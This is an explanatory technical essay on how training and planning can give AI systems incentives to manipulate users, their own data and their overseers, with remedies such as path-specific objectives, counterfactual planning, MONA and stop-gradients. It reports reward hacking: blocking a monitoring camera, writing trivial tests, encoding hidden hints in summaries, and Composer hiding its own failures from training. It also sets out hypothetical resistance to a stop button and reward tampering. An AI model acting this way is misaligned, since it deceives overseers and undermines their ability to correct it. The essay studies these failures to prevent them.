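*Agent Incentives* analysed this redesign in theory but did not test it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) later examined what happens when a system keeps serving a person's original preferences. In one example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. He initially hates the idea, but would want more of them once he believed them. If the system maximises his total satisfaction over more than two steps, judging each step by his preferences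 at the time, it converts him, because his later approval outweighs his initial dislike. Judging every step by his initial preferences prevents this. But if Bob already believes the theories when the system starts, this approach will keep him believing them, and will convert him back if he changes his mind.

A system that serves a person's original preferences can also change that person. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves his initial ambition persuades him to become a poet and then keeps him from quitting.

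These examples are consistent with the diagram because the two definitions of incentive differ. An ICI requires the reward to depend on the person's changed opinions, whereas Carroll and colleagues say there is an incentive for influence whenever every optimal policy changes how the person's preferences develop. In the poet's case, the system is rewarded for promoting a particular life, and the change in preferences accompanies that life. Carroll and colleagues also compared eight objectives, including several that try to account for changing preferences, and found that each either risks undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only permitted policy.

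### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turns the recommender's redesign into a general method. The designer first marks part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, as *delicate*, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate manipulation. The agent then receives credit only for effects that do not pass through the delicate part.

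Let Z be the delicate variable, a the action under consideration and ā a default action. The agent's score for a is the reward that would follow if everything else responded to a but Z took the value it would have had under ā:

score(a) = E[U(a, Z_ā)].

At the bridge, the designer could mark the camera's view as delicate and use €8 as the default toll. The score for a €2 toll on a busy morning would then combine the traffic at €2 with the unobstructed view at €8. With this combination, the camera would read "clear" 10% of the time instead of 55%, so the planner would charge €8.

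The designer can choose Z_ā in several ways. The most principled is to simulate how the delicate variable would develop under a trusted policy. A simpler way is to use a rule for how it normally changes, and simpler still is to hold it at its present value. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt point out that the frozen model of a user's preferences and planning with the current reward function both use this last method.

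In the first of two toy tests of the idea, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1. The short route gives 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short route. When the person's position is marked as delicate and held fixed in the calculation, the agent takes the long route. If a random action pushes the person into the river anyway, the agent takes the short route, because it still responds to the person's position even though it has no incentive to control it.

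The second test used the recommendation simulation of Krueger and colleagues, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users became more interested in whatever they saw. Marking their preferences as delicate slowed the drift in those preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy. It did not stop the drift, and even random recommendations caused some.

The method's main condition is that the delicate part must also be *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues say that one bad example can disprove stability, but that proving it is hard. The scores are also hard to calculate. When planning covers more than one step, experiments alone cannot reveal these effects, because the delicate variable has to follow one action while the rest of the world follows another. A simulator can do this, but only if it is accurate.

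### Planning in a deliberately altered world

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) shows the alteration explicitly with two diagrams. The *learning world* shows the agent acting in reality, collecting records and training a predictor. The *planning world* is the model the agent uses to choose its actions. At each step, the agent builds a planning world from what it has learned, finds the action that scores best there, and takes that action in the real world. In an ordinary planner, the planning world is meant to match the learning world, while in a counterfactual planner it differs in a chosen way.

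Holtman's central example is a paperclip-making agent with a terminal through which people can correct its reward function. The agent can either make 10 paperclips or make none and use the terminal to enter a new reward function that gives a reward of 10^10000 at the next step. If the planning world represents the terminal accurately, the agent rewrites its reward function. It would fight for control of the terminal even with a 1% chance of winning.

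In the safer design, every reward in the planning world uses the reward function currently on the terminal. This design removes the arrows from later terminal signals to the rewards and to the agent's actions. Typing in the new function would waste a step and bring no extra reward, so the agent makes paperclips. People can still correct the real agent, because it builds a new planning world with the latest reward function at every step. The idea is the same as planning with the current reward function and ignoring future changes, but the two diagrams make it easier to see which assumption is false and where the agent uses it.

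Similarly, a stop button exists in the real world, but pressing it has no effect in the planning world, so the agent has no direct reason to prevent anyone from pressing it. Holtman adds a time limit and a device that stops the agent when its expected score becomes suspiciously high. He also describes an agent that plans only a fixed number of steps ahead.

The agent still has indirect incentives to interfere with the terminal and the button. Although it is indifferent to the terminal's signal, it has a reason to take the terminal's metal, which could become paperclips. It might also plan to threaten people into making paperclips, and find in its planning world that the threats work better if it first blocks access to the button. Stopping the agent does not automatically stop any helper programs it has built.

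Input tampering also survives. If the reward comes from a sensor that counts paperclips, the agent can alter the sensor or the computer memory that stores its readings. Holtman's partial remedies include capping the reward at each step, which limits the total gain from tampering to some amount B, and placing alarms around the equipment. With a penalty of 200B for setting off an alarm, even a plan with a 99% chance of going undetected has an expected gain of at most

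0.99 × B − 0.01 × 200B = −1.01B.

These measures depend on the planning world predicting the alarms correctly. Holtman argues from diagrams and small calculations like this one. In earlier work, he simulated an agent that behaves the same way as the one with the safer terminal.

He also applies the method to a predictor, his *counterfactual oracle*. In its planning world, people always see a blank screen, and the oracle chooses the answer that best predicts what happens next. At the bridge, it would forecast the traffic that would occur if no driver saw the forecast, and then publish it. The oracle would gain nothing from a self-fulfilling answer, since nobody in the planning world reads its answers.

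An earlier design by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke sometimes actually hides the oracle's answer, which provides examples to learn from. In Holtman's version the blank screen never occurs in the real world, so the predictor must infer its effects from other evidence. He suggests using occasions when the oracle answered an unrelated question, because those answers were as uninformative about the present question as a blank screen would be. Drivers who had seen a forecast for a different bridge might provide such evidence. The oracle's answers become hard to interpret if people in the planning world react to the blank screen by consulting a second oracle.

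### Later tests with short-sighted training

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct later tests. Its method trains an agent on the immediate reward for each action plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. Rewards from later steps are not credited to earlier actions. The paper uses a causal influence diagram to prove that the agent can have an ICI on its current reward and on the overseer's approval, but not on later states or rewards. It describes the content-recommendation redesign as a special case with no reward from the environment.

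One test resembles the bridge camera example. An agent in a small grid earns a point for each block it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it sees this happen. With ordinary long-term training, the agent learned to block the camera with one of its two blocks and then push both into the hole. With the new method, it pushed one block into the hole as intended.

In another experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests. It scored high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with the new method scored lower but wrote better code.

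At the bridge, this method would close the paths through retraining and through the reward model, because both benefit the planner on later mornings. It would not stop the planner from attracting lorries, since the toll, the blocked camera and the reward all occur on the same morning. The planner could still gain by misleading the official who judges its tolls. Farquhar and colleagues accept both limits, and add that an agent trained this way will miss good strategies that its overseer does not understand.

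They also tested whether a frozen model could replace the overseer. A language model had to summarize loan applications without stating the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject them using only the summaries. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more harshly for some applicants. The new method prevented this, but the hints returned when the approval score came from running a frozen copy of the decision-maker on each summary and checking whether its decision was right. The copy's parameters were fixed, but its decisions still depended on the summary.

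## Can training give a predictor a reason to shape its own future inputs and data?

Training can give a predictor a reason to shape its future inputs and data if any process that updates or selects the predictor takes losses from later rounds into account, even when each update uses only today's loss. At the bridge, the log that the forecaster uses as input tonight includes this morning's traffic. If the city also retrains the forecaster on that log, this morning's traffic changes the forecaster too.

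### Two mornings at the bridge

Take the version of the bridge where the city publishes the forecast and drivers react to it. Let P stand for the forecaster's parameters, and number the mornings with subscripts. Within each morning the diagram is as before, except that P also has an arrow into the forecast F. These arrows join the first morning to the second:

- M₁ → H₂: the log that the forecaster reads before the second morning includes the first morning's reading.
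- T₁ → T₂: a bad jam may put drivers off the bridge for days.
- F₁ → P₂ and M₁ → P₂: the city updates the forecaster by comparing its forecast with the reading.

Only the arrows into P₂ depend on how the city trains. If the city trains once on a fixed set of old records and then freezes the forecaster, those arrows don't exist. The records may show how drivers reacted to an earlier forecaster, but the present one can't change them. If the city retrains every month, the arrows appear at the end of each month. Under continual online learning, they appear every morning. In all three cases, today's forecast can still affect tomorrow's input through the log.

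These arrows do not create an incentive by themselves. If only L₁ counts, no path from F₁ through the second morning leads back to L₁, so the diagram admits no instrumental control incentive on anything that happens then. If L₂ counts as well, the forecaster can have a reason to influence the second morning. The paths through H₂ and P₂ reach L₂ only by way of the second forecast, so by the rule from the last section they give a reason only to make the log or the forecaster more informative. The path

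F₁ → T₁ → T₂ → M₂ → L₂

bypasses the second forecast, and gives a reason to make the traffic itself more predictable.

Suppose Monday's forecast appears too late to change Monday's traffic, but a warning of an 80% chance of a jam persuades many regular drivers to buy train tickets from Tuesday onwards. This replaces the path through T₁ with a direct effect of F₁ on T₂. The chance of a jam is 50% on Monday, and on Tuesday it is 50% without the warning and 10% with it.

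| Monday's forecast | Monday's expected penalty | Tuesday's expected penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.43 |

An update that uses only Monday's loss favours the honest forecast. But if the city runs several forecasters and keeps the one with the lowest total loss, or the one that did best on Tuesday, that selection favours the exaggerated forecast.

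### The unit tests of 2020

Krueger and colleagues used the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change that a learner causes in its own data. They built two very simple tests of when a learner meant to optimize only its present performance would exploit such a change.

In the supervised test, the learner predicts two random numbers at each step. Both have a mean of zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But predicting more than 0.5 for the second number makes the first number exactly zero at the next step. With squared error, a prediction just above 0.5 raises the expected error by about 0.25 at the current step and lowers it by σ² at the next, where σ² is the first number's usual variance.

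The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that a program plays against its own previous move. It receives these rewards:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always gains ½ now and loses 1 next time. A learner that maximises only its current reward should therefore defect.

Ordinary learning algorithms passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The researchers judged each learner only on the last step of the interval. With large populations, the learners often failed, even though the loss and the rewards were the same as before.

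Failures were more common with larger populations and shorter intervals. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusual learner that gives up some performance now for more later, and shorter intervals give copying more chances to spread that learner.

Some learners failed even when the interval was a single step, so a longer time horizon could not fully explain the failures. The other part of the explanation is the correlation between a learner's current and previous actions. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, which puts it in the better row of the table.

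Krueger and colleagues isolated this effect using Q-learning, which here keeps a running average of the reward for each move. If the previous move were random, the averages would be 0 for defecting and −½ for cooperating. If every move repeated the previous one, defecting would average −½ and cooperating 0, so cooperating would look better. When given a favourable starting state and one invented memory of defecting, 10 of 30 Q-learners settled on mostly cooperating. Without such a start, they always learned to defect.

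*Scheming AIs* (2023) uses these results to show that training on separate episodes can reward effects that carry over from one episode to another. It gives the example of 1,000 programs that each play 100 games of StarCraft, where the designers keep the program that does best in the final game. This selection would reward anything a program did in the first 99 games that helped it in the last.

### Context swapping and the recommender

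The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, trains several learners in separate copies of the environment and moves each learner to the next copy at every step. If there are more copies than steps between one selection and the next, no learner encounters the results of its own actions in that time.

Suppose the forecasters at two identical bridges swap places on Monday night. The forecaster that exaggerated on Monday spends Tuesday at the other bridge, and its total penalty is 0.34 + 0.25 = 0.59. The honest forecaster moves to the quiet bridge and has a total penalty of 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34, so selection favours honesty.

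Context swapping reduced failures in both unit tests to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of 10 with selection at every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Every Q-learner that used context swapping passed.

Krueger and colleagues also tried population-based training on their simulated recommender from the last section, whose users grow more interested in whatever they see. Users also visited more often when they liked what they saw. The researchers compared 20 learners with and without population-based training, over 20 pairs of runs. Selection took place every 10 steps and used only accuracy.

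Population-based training raised accuracy sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. When learners were compared at equal accuracy, population-based training caused more change above about 60% accuracy and less below it. Some change is built into the simulation whatever the system does, so the result is evidence that selection can increase change, but not that real recommenders behave this way.

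Context swapping did not work in this simulation. The copies began with identical users but diverged, so a learner that moved to another copy would face users with different interests. When Farquhar and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds, swapping slowed the drift at first because it slowed learning. Later it improved accuracy, and the drift ended up larger. They also point out that each learner eventually returns to the same copy, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it.

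More recent work studies language models rather than simulated clicks. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) argues that feedback from users is easier to game than feedback from hired annotators, because a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it. The paper also predicts that any manipulation will become more effective as methods for training over long horizons improve.

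### What a stop-gradient cuts

Most training adjusts parameters using a *gradient*, the slope of the loss as each parameter changes. At the bridge, the forecast p affects the expected penalty directly and also by changing the true chance of a jam, q. The penalty is p² − 2pq + q, and with an influence of 0.8 its slope has two parts:

- directly through the forecast: 2(p − q)
- through the traffic: 0.8 × (1 − 2p)

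A *stop-gradient* is an instruction in the training code to treat the current value of q as a constant when calculating the slope, which removes the second part.

The two kinds of update move the forecast in opposite directions when the city publishes 70%, which makes the true chance 66%. The direct part of the slope is 0.08 and the part through the traffic is −0.32, for a total of −0.24. Training moves against the slope, so an update that uses the total raises the forecast, and further updates take it to 100%. An update with a stop-gradient uses only the direct part, so it lowers the forecast towards 66%. That also lowers the true chance a little, so the next update lowers the forecast again. The forecast stops changing only when p = q, which is the definition of a self-consistent forecast.

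Ordinary supervised training automatically treats each morning's recorded outcome, a 1 or a 0, as a fixed number, even if the forecast helped cause it. Treutlein and Hudson show in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that the average of these updates equals the update with a stop-gradient.

Learning by trial and error has no such protection. A program could publish forecasts at random, record the average penalty for each, and settle on the forecast with the lowest average. Those averages would include each forecast's effect on the traffic, so at this bridge the program would settle on 0 or 100%. Treutlein and Hudson give policy gradients, a standard method in reinforcement learning, as another example. The arrow from the forecast to the traffic exists under all these methods. In the terms of Krueger and colleagues, the incentive is present, and a stop-gradient only hides it from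 that update.

### Which forecast retraining reaches

Stop-gradients push repeated training towards self-consistent forecasts, but training does not always reach one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* gives ε < γ/β as the standard condition for full retraining to do so, where ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model, γ describes how sharply the loss curves, and β describes how quickly its slope can change. For the Brier score, γ and β both equal 2, so the condition at the bridge is an influence below 1.

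Small updates can converge on a self-consistent forecast when full retraining does not. Suppose drivers avoid predicted jams, so each extra point in the forecast lowers the true chance of a jam by 1.25 points, and the self-consistent forecast is 50%. Full retraining moves the forecast from 60% to 37.5%, then to about 66% and then 30%, getting further from 50% each time. Small updates converge to 50% because Treutlein and Hudson's condition for them only rules out forecasts that reinforce themselves too strongly.

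Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, separates the outcome into a part that does not depend on the model and a part that does. At the bridge with an influence of 0.8, the next forecast is

0.1 + 0.8 × the present forecast.

Hardt calls the 0.1 a stable signal, and it fixes the resting point found earlier, 0.1/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5. The city can calculate this value after two rounds of retraining. In the earlier run of 100%, 90% and 82%, the second change is 0.8 times the first, and this ratio is the strength of the influence, the 0.8 in the formula. The calculation assumes plenty of data and drivers who keep reacting in the same way.

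Hardt also shows that a penalty on large predictions can make retraining converge when the influence is stronger than 1, but the resulting predictions may be inaccurate. Suppose a video would attract s minutes of viewing on its own merits, and each predicted minute adds 1.5 more because the site displays the video more prominently. With a penalty weight of 1, the prediction settles at 2s minutes, while people watch for 4s minutes. The site would rank its videos correctly but predict only half the viewing time of each.

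When several forecasts are self-consistent, the starting point can determine which one training reaches. *Approximate Regions of Attraction in Learning with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (Dong, Zhang and Ratliff, 2021) gives a yes-or-no example in which forecasts of 0% and 100% both come true exactly. In its formula, the dividing line between starting points that lead to 0% and those that lead to 100% is at about 23%. Starting from 20%, full retraining gives 17%, 11%, 2% and then almost zero. Starting from 25%, it gives 28%, 33%, 45%, 65%, 87% and eventually 100%. Both end points have a penalty of zero. If the event were a jam, the city's first guess would determine whether the bridge was always clear or always blocked.

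Treutlein and Hudson consider this an advantage because training does not select among self-consistent forecasts based on their consequences. They would still prefer predictors that forecast only what they cannot influence, partly because a predictor might influence the world to find a self-consistent forecast.

Language models can also shape their own data when developers train new versions on text that older versions wrote. Hardt's idealised model again settles on the stable signal, here the fresh human-written text. If 90% of each new training set comes from the previous version, each round removes a tenth of the remaining error, leaving about 35% of the original error after ten rounds. If developers instead keep all the old text and add new material in the same proportions, the total number of rounds must eventually grow about a thousandfold to halve the remaining error.

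### Influence without a gradient through the world

Hudson's four routes to steering, which came up earlier, all work without any gradient through the world.

A predictor may search over its possible answers. Suppose the bridge forecaster contains a good model of the drivers, tests every forecast on that model each evening, and publishes the one with the lowest expected penalty. It will publish 0% or 100%. A stop-gradient during training doesn't prevent this search, because the search happens after training. Hudson notes that designers might build the search deliberately or training might produce it.

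A predictor may also generalise badly from historical data. The rules "report the true probability" and "report whatever will score best" give identical answers on old records that the predictor could not affect. Once the city publishes the forecasts, the first rule gives 50% and the second gives 0 or 100%. Treutlein and Hudson suggest that a model trained on history may never learn to optimise outcomes, because doing so brings no advantage on that data. This is somewhat reassuring, but training on the same data would not penalise a model that had learned the second rule.

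Developers might also stop using gradients. For example, they could change parameters at random and keep any change that lowers the penalty on live mornings. This method would respond to all of the forecast's effects, including its effect on the traffic.

The remaining route is selection, which needs no unusual technology. Developers routinely save copies of a model during training, called *checkpoints*, and then choose which to use. Suppose one checkpoint of the bridge predictor always predicts a 50% chance of a jam, another always predicts 100%, and jams occurred on half the mornings in the old records.

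| Checkpoint | Expected penalty on old records | Expected penalty when published |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always 100% | 0.50 | 0.10 |

A test on the old records would reject the second checkpoint, but a month's live trial of each would select it. One checkpoint's errors only have to happen to make traffic more predictable, even if neither checkpoint has learned to steer. The pressure from a single choice is limited, since picking the best of 16 checkpoints conveys at most four bits of information, but it adds up if developers repeat the process. Competition between companies could have the same effect if customers buy whichever forecaster has the best record.

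Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a commercial coding assistant that learns from its own deployment. Cursor, the company that makes Composer, turns users' responses into rewards, trains the model on them, and releases a new checkpoint as often as every five hours if it passes the company's tests. In live comparisons for Composer 1.5, users kept 2.28% more of its edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages. These figures may well reflect better code, but users could also complain less because their expectations have changed.

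Composer learned to influence its own training data. At first, the developers discarded any example where it made an invalid request to a software tool. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks where it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the training data. The developers fixed this by counting the invalid requests as bad examples. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it did not write.

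Composer acts as well as predicts, but a forecaster that only predicts could find the same loophole if it learned by trial and error. If the city discarded the data from every morning on which the forecaster crashed, crashing on the mornings that were hardest to predict would improve its record. For such reasons, Bengio and colleagues require that consequence-invariant training not use deployment results to update a predictor or to choose later ones.

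### When the planner's training changes the world model

In the cases so far, the problem came from the predictor's own loss or record. A world model can also acquire the planner's incentives if updates meant to raise the planner's return change the world model's parameters.

Several current systems train the predictor separately from the part that chooses actions. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) learns to predict from video and some robot recordings, and a planner then searches for actions with the model held fixed. Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4 (2025) trains its policy on Minecraft play simulated by its world model, whose main network stays frozen. A planner can still exploit the errors in such a model, but training does not reward the model for making them.

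Another approach trains one model to produce both actions and predictions. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) analyses models that learn from demonstrations to output the next action and what follows it. Because the two tasks share parameters, learning to act can alter the predictions. But the model is trained to match the demonstrations, so it gets no credit for a high return. DeepMind's earlier MuZero (2019) is an intermediate case. Its model learns to predict rewards, future returns and the moves its own search will choose, so the planner helps determine what counts as a correct prediction.

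*Mismatched No More* (2022), by Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues, trains the model and the policy on a single objective, a lower bound on the expected return. This objective keeps the model close to the real data, but it also trains the model to increase the return.

If that tie is too loose, the forecast can become biased, as in the bridge example. Suppose the city trains the world model to maximise the predicted chance of a clear road, minus five times the squared error of its forecast. If q is the true chance of a jam, the best-scoring forecast of a jam is q − 0.1, ten percentage points too optimistic.

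Suppose that on quiet mornings the true chance of a jam is 15% at a toll of €8 and 10% at €2, and that the planner starts by charging €8. The return-seeking updates affect only the forecast for the toll the planner uses, so the €8 forecast falls to 5% while the €2 forecast stays at 10%. The planner keeps charging €8, although €2 is better.

Using real returns instead of predicted ones causes a different distortion. The planner in the earlier example charges €8 only when the forecast is above 50%. On quiet mornings, the chance of a jam might be 10% at €2 and 5% at €8. If the planner's real reward also trains the forecaster, the forecaster can learn to output a false forecast of 60% on those mornings, because the planner then charges €8, the better toll, which halves the number of jams.

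In Hudson's toy experiment, the predictor learned to steer the decision-maker's choice when training updates passed through that choice, which is some evidence that this kind of link matters. The main results also held when Hudson first trained the model on historical data, so starting with honest predictions did not seem to protect it.

A stop-gradient between the world model's output and the planner's loss would prevent both distortions at the bridge. But the planner would still decide which tolls appear in the records. If it never charges €2, the world model will get no new data about that toll, and any error in the forecast for it will remain.

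## Can two harmless parts form a system with an incentive?

A stop-gradient can keep the planner's rewards out of the predictor's updates, but the two modules may still pursue a goal together that neither has alone. The standard example is *actor-critic* reinforcement learning. The critic is trained to estimate the reward for each action accurately, and the actor is trained to choose actions that the critic rates highly. Neither training objective is the reward itself, but together the two modules learn to maximize it.

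### Rewards of 1 and 3

Suppose the city replaces the bridge's forecaster and planner with a critic and an actor. Suppose also that a toll of €8 always clears the bridge and a toll of €2 always fills it. The city awards 3 points for a clear morning and 1 point for a full one.

The critic stores an estimate of the reward for each toll, and the actor stores the toll it will charge. After each morning, training moves the critic's estimate for that morning's toll halfway towards the reward, then sets the actor to the toll with the higher estimate. Once the critic has learned that €2 earns 1 point and €8 earns 3, the actor charges €8 every day.

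Then a festival begins. The city wants as many visitors as possible, so it swaps the scores, and a full bridge now earns 3 points. On the third morning, the city charges the other toll as part of a routine trial.

| Morning after the swap | Toll | Reward | New estimate for €2 | New estimate for €8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €8 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | €8 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | €2 (trial) | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
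| 4 | €2 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The actor and critic together now fill the bridge as reliably as they used to clear it. The critic's squared error was 4 on the first morning. Training reduced that error by correcting the critic's estimates, and the actor followed those estimates.

Without the trial, the estimate for €8 would have fallen towards 1 but never below it, and the actor would have kept charging €8. The critic would have looked almost perfectly accurate even though its estimate for €2 was wrong.

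### Christiano's objection

Let Q be the critic's two estimates, A the toll, T the traffic and R the reward. Y is the critic's estimate for the toll the actor charges, and it is also the actor's score. The critic's score is W = −(R − Y)². The diagram has these arrows:

- A → T → R: the toll determines the traffic, which determines the reward.
- Q → Y and A → Y: the toll picks out one of the critic's estimates.
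- Y → W and R → W: the critic's score compares that estimate with the reward.

The critic's only directed path to its score is Q → Y → W, and the actor's is A → Y. Neither path includes the traffic or the reward, so under the single-decision test neither module has an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the traffic or the reward. The actor can change the traffic, but the traffic does not affect its score. The critic's score depends on the reward, but its estimates cannot change the reward once the toll is fixed.

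*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano used this case in 2019 to question the reliability of incentive analysis. The test gives a plainly wrong answer, that the system has no incentive to influence the traffic or the reward, if the critic is drawn as the sole decision-maker and the actor as an ordinary chance variable. Drawing the system this way seems reasonable because the actor only follows advice.

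Kenton and colleagues accept the example but argue that its diagram is wrong. The correct diagram, they say, has two decision-makers, while the ICI is defined for only one. A concept for several agents would need to capture the joint influence of the actor and the critic. They also offer a coarser diagram, A → T → R, which leaves out the critic and makes the reward the actor's utility. This diagram does admit an ICI on the traffic.

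### Mechanised causal graphs

Choosing between these diagrams requires a way to tell which parts of a system are agents. Kenton and colleagues define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different consequences. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

A *mechanised causal graph* represents this kind of adaptation by giving each variable a second node for the rule that governs it. In the bridge example, T̃ is the way tolls affect traffic, R̃ is the city's points scheme, and Ã and Q̃ are the rules that the actor and the critic follow. An arrow from one rule to another means that changing the first changes the second, with all the other rules held fixed. Unlike ordinary causal arrows, these arrows can form loops.

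In their main example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares and chooses left or right. It goes the way it chose 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so choosing right finds it 70% of the time. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, a mouse that has learned about the change chooses left. If the ice instead starts sending the mouse the wrong way 75% of the time, a mouse that has learned this also chooses left. The mouse's rule therefore has arrows from the rules for both the cheese and the ice.

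Another experiment distinguishes the goal from the means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so position matters only as a means. Getting the cheese affects nothing further in the model, yet the mouse still adapts when the rule for getting the cheese changes, so the method labels getting the cheese a utility. Kenton and colleagues prove that the method recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions, including that agents respond optimally and that the experimenter can change every rule.

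The answer often depends on whether the system includes the process that created it. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a thermostat rewired from a heater to an air conditioner. When the room gets colder, the thermostat calls for more cooling. It does not adapt to the rewiring, so by this test the thermostat alone is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the air conditioner, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent.

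Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction for reinforcement learning, where the training process is an agent but the finished policy generally is not. If the city had frozen the actor before the festival, the actor would have kept charging €8, so an auditor who examined only the frozen actor would miss the part of the system that responds to the points scheme. A frozen program could still pass the test by itself if, for example, it read the city's announcement of the new points and changed the toll in response.

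The mechanised graph of the actor-critic pair has arrows from T̃ and R̃ to Q̃, and from Q̃ to Ã, but none from T̃ to Ã. If somebody holds the critic's estimates fixed at 1 and 3, the actor charges €8 however tolls affect traffic. If the critic can adapt, a change in how tolls affect traffic reaches the actor through the critic's estimates. The procedure finds two agents, one maximising Y and the other maximising W.

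This also explains why Christiano's diagram is misleading. Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphical incentive analysis is reliable only when no arrows point into the rules of non-decision variables. Christiano's diagram treats the actor as a non-decision variable, but the actor's rule depends on the critic's rule.

The earlier recommender scored on predicted clicks can break the same condition. If its model of the user was trained on past clicks, the rule for predicted clicks depends on how posts influence opinions. The ordinary diagram is the same whether or not the model was trained this way.

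The labels also depend on which variables the modeller includes. The procedure labels a thermometer's blueprint a decision if the blueprint is in the graph, and otherwise labels the finished thermometer a decision. This dependence explains how the actor-critic system can have two agents in one graph and one in another, but both graphs must predict its behaviour correctly.

### When a group counts as one agent

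Kenton and colleagues did not prove that their coarser diagram was valid, but *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) does. It uses *causal abstraction*, a test of whether a simple causal model faithfully summarises a detailed one. The modeller specifies how to translate the detailed variables and interventions into simple ones. The simple model is valid if changing the detailed system and then translating the outcome gives the same probabilities as translating the change and applying it to the simple model.

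A group of agents counts as a single agent when a valid simple model treats it as one that chooses rationally according to some utility function. The members do not need to share plans or know about each other, because the definition concerns which model predicts the group's behaviour.

For the actor-critic pair, the simple model keeps the toll, traffic and reward, and drops the critic. Let s be the chance of a clear bridge at a given toll. The critic's estimate for that toll is

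s × (reward for a clear bridge) + (1 − s) × (reward for a full bridge).

The actor charges the toll with the higher estimate. A single agent that maximises reward would compare the same two numbers, so the toll is the same in both models, whatever the points scheme and however tolls affect traffic. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the simple model is a valid abstraction and that its one agent maximises the reward. They use yes-or-no rewards, but the comparison works the same way with the city's points.

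The simple model has no variable for the critic, so it cannot predict what happens if someone sabotages the critic's estimates. It also describes only where the rules settle, not the first few mornings of the festival. Jørgensen and colleagues note that some learning systems cycle between strategies without settling.

Having the same goal does not necessarily make two agents one. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and receive the same payoff:

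| | Other chooses 0 | Other chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One chooses 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One chooses 1 | 0 | 2 |

If both choose 0, neither can do better by switching alone, so the pair may keep choosing 0. A single agent in charge of both choices would always choose 1 for both, so the single-agent model predicts the pair's behavior wrongly. The procedure in *Discovering Agents* has the opposite weakness, because it merges a human and a robot with the same utility into one agent.

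How a group combines its members' preferences also affects how well it can be modeled as an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences, predicted the new pollution levels by treating each country as an agent, and compared the predictions with a forecast that pollution would stay at its original level. The country-level model reduced the error by 95% when each country chose the level with the highest total benefit to its citizens and used payments to keep them honest about their preferences, and by 89% with median voting. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the model did 9% worse than the constant forecast.

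The paper also gives a condition that rules out a collective agent. Any variable counts as an agent if its utility is constant, so the condition concerns only *non-trivial* agents, whose behaviour changes in at least some circumstances. A high-level variable cannot be a non-trivial agent if none of the rules behind it responds to any other rule and the translation loses no information about the variable's direct causes. At the bridge, freezing both modules' rules would meet the first part of this condition, but letting training continue would not.

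### Whether the critic reaches the actor

The two papers use almost the same graph for the actor-critic pair. The comparison below shows the arrows implied by the papers' equations and by the *Discovering Agents* rule for linking mechanisms.

| Arrow | Kenton and colleagues | Jørgensen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A → T and T → R | yes | yes |
| Q → Y and A → Y | yes | yes |
| Y → W and R → W | yes | yes |
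| Q → A | no | no |
| T̃ → Q̃ and R̃ → Q̃ | yes | yes |
| Q̃ → Ã | yes | yes |
| Ã → Q̃ | yes | no |

In both papers, the critic affects the actor's rule but not the individual decision. The actor does not read the critic's output before choosing. If it did, the graph would have an arrow Q → A, which would complete the path

Q → A → T → R → W.

The critic alone would then admit an ICI on the toll, the traffic and the reward. The original bridge planner reads the forecast each night, so its diagram has the corresponding arrow, F → A. To apply the actor-critic result to a predictor and a planner, one therefore needs to know whether the planner uses the predictor for each decision or only learned from it during training.

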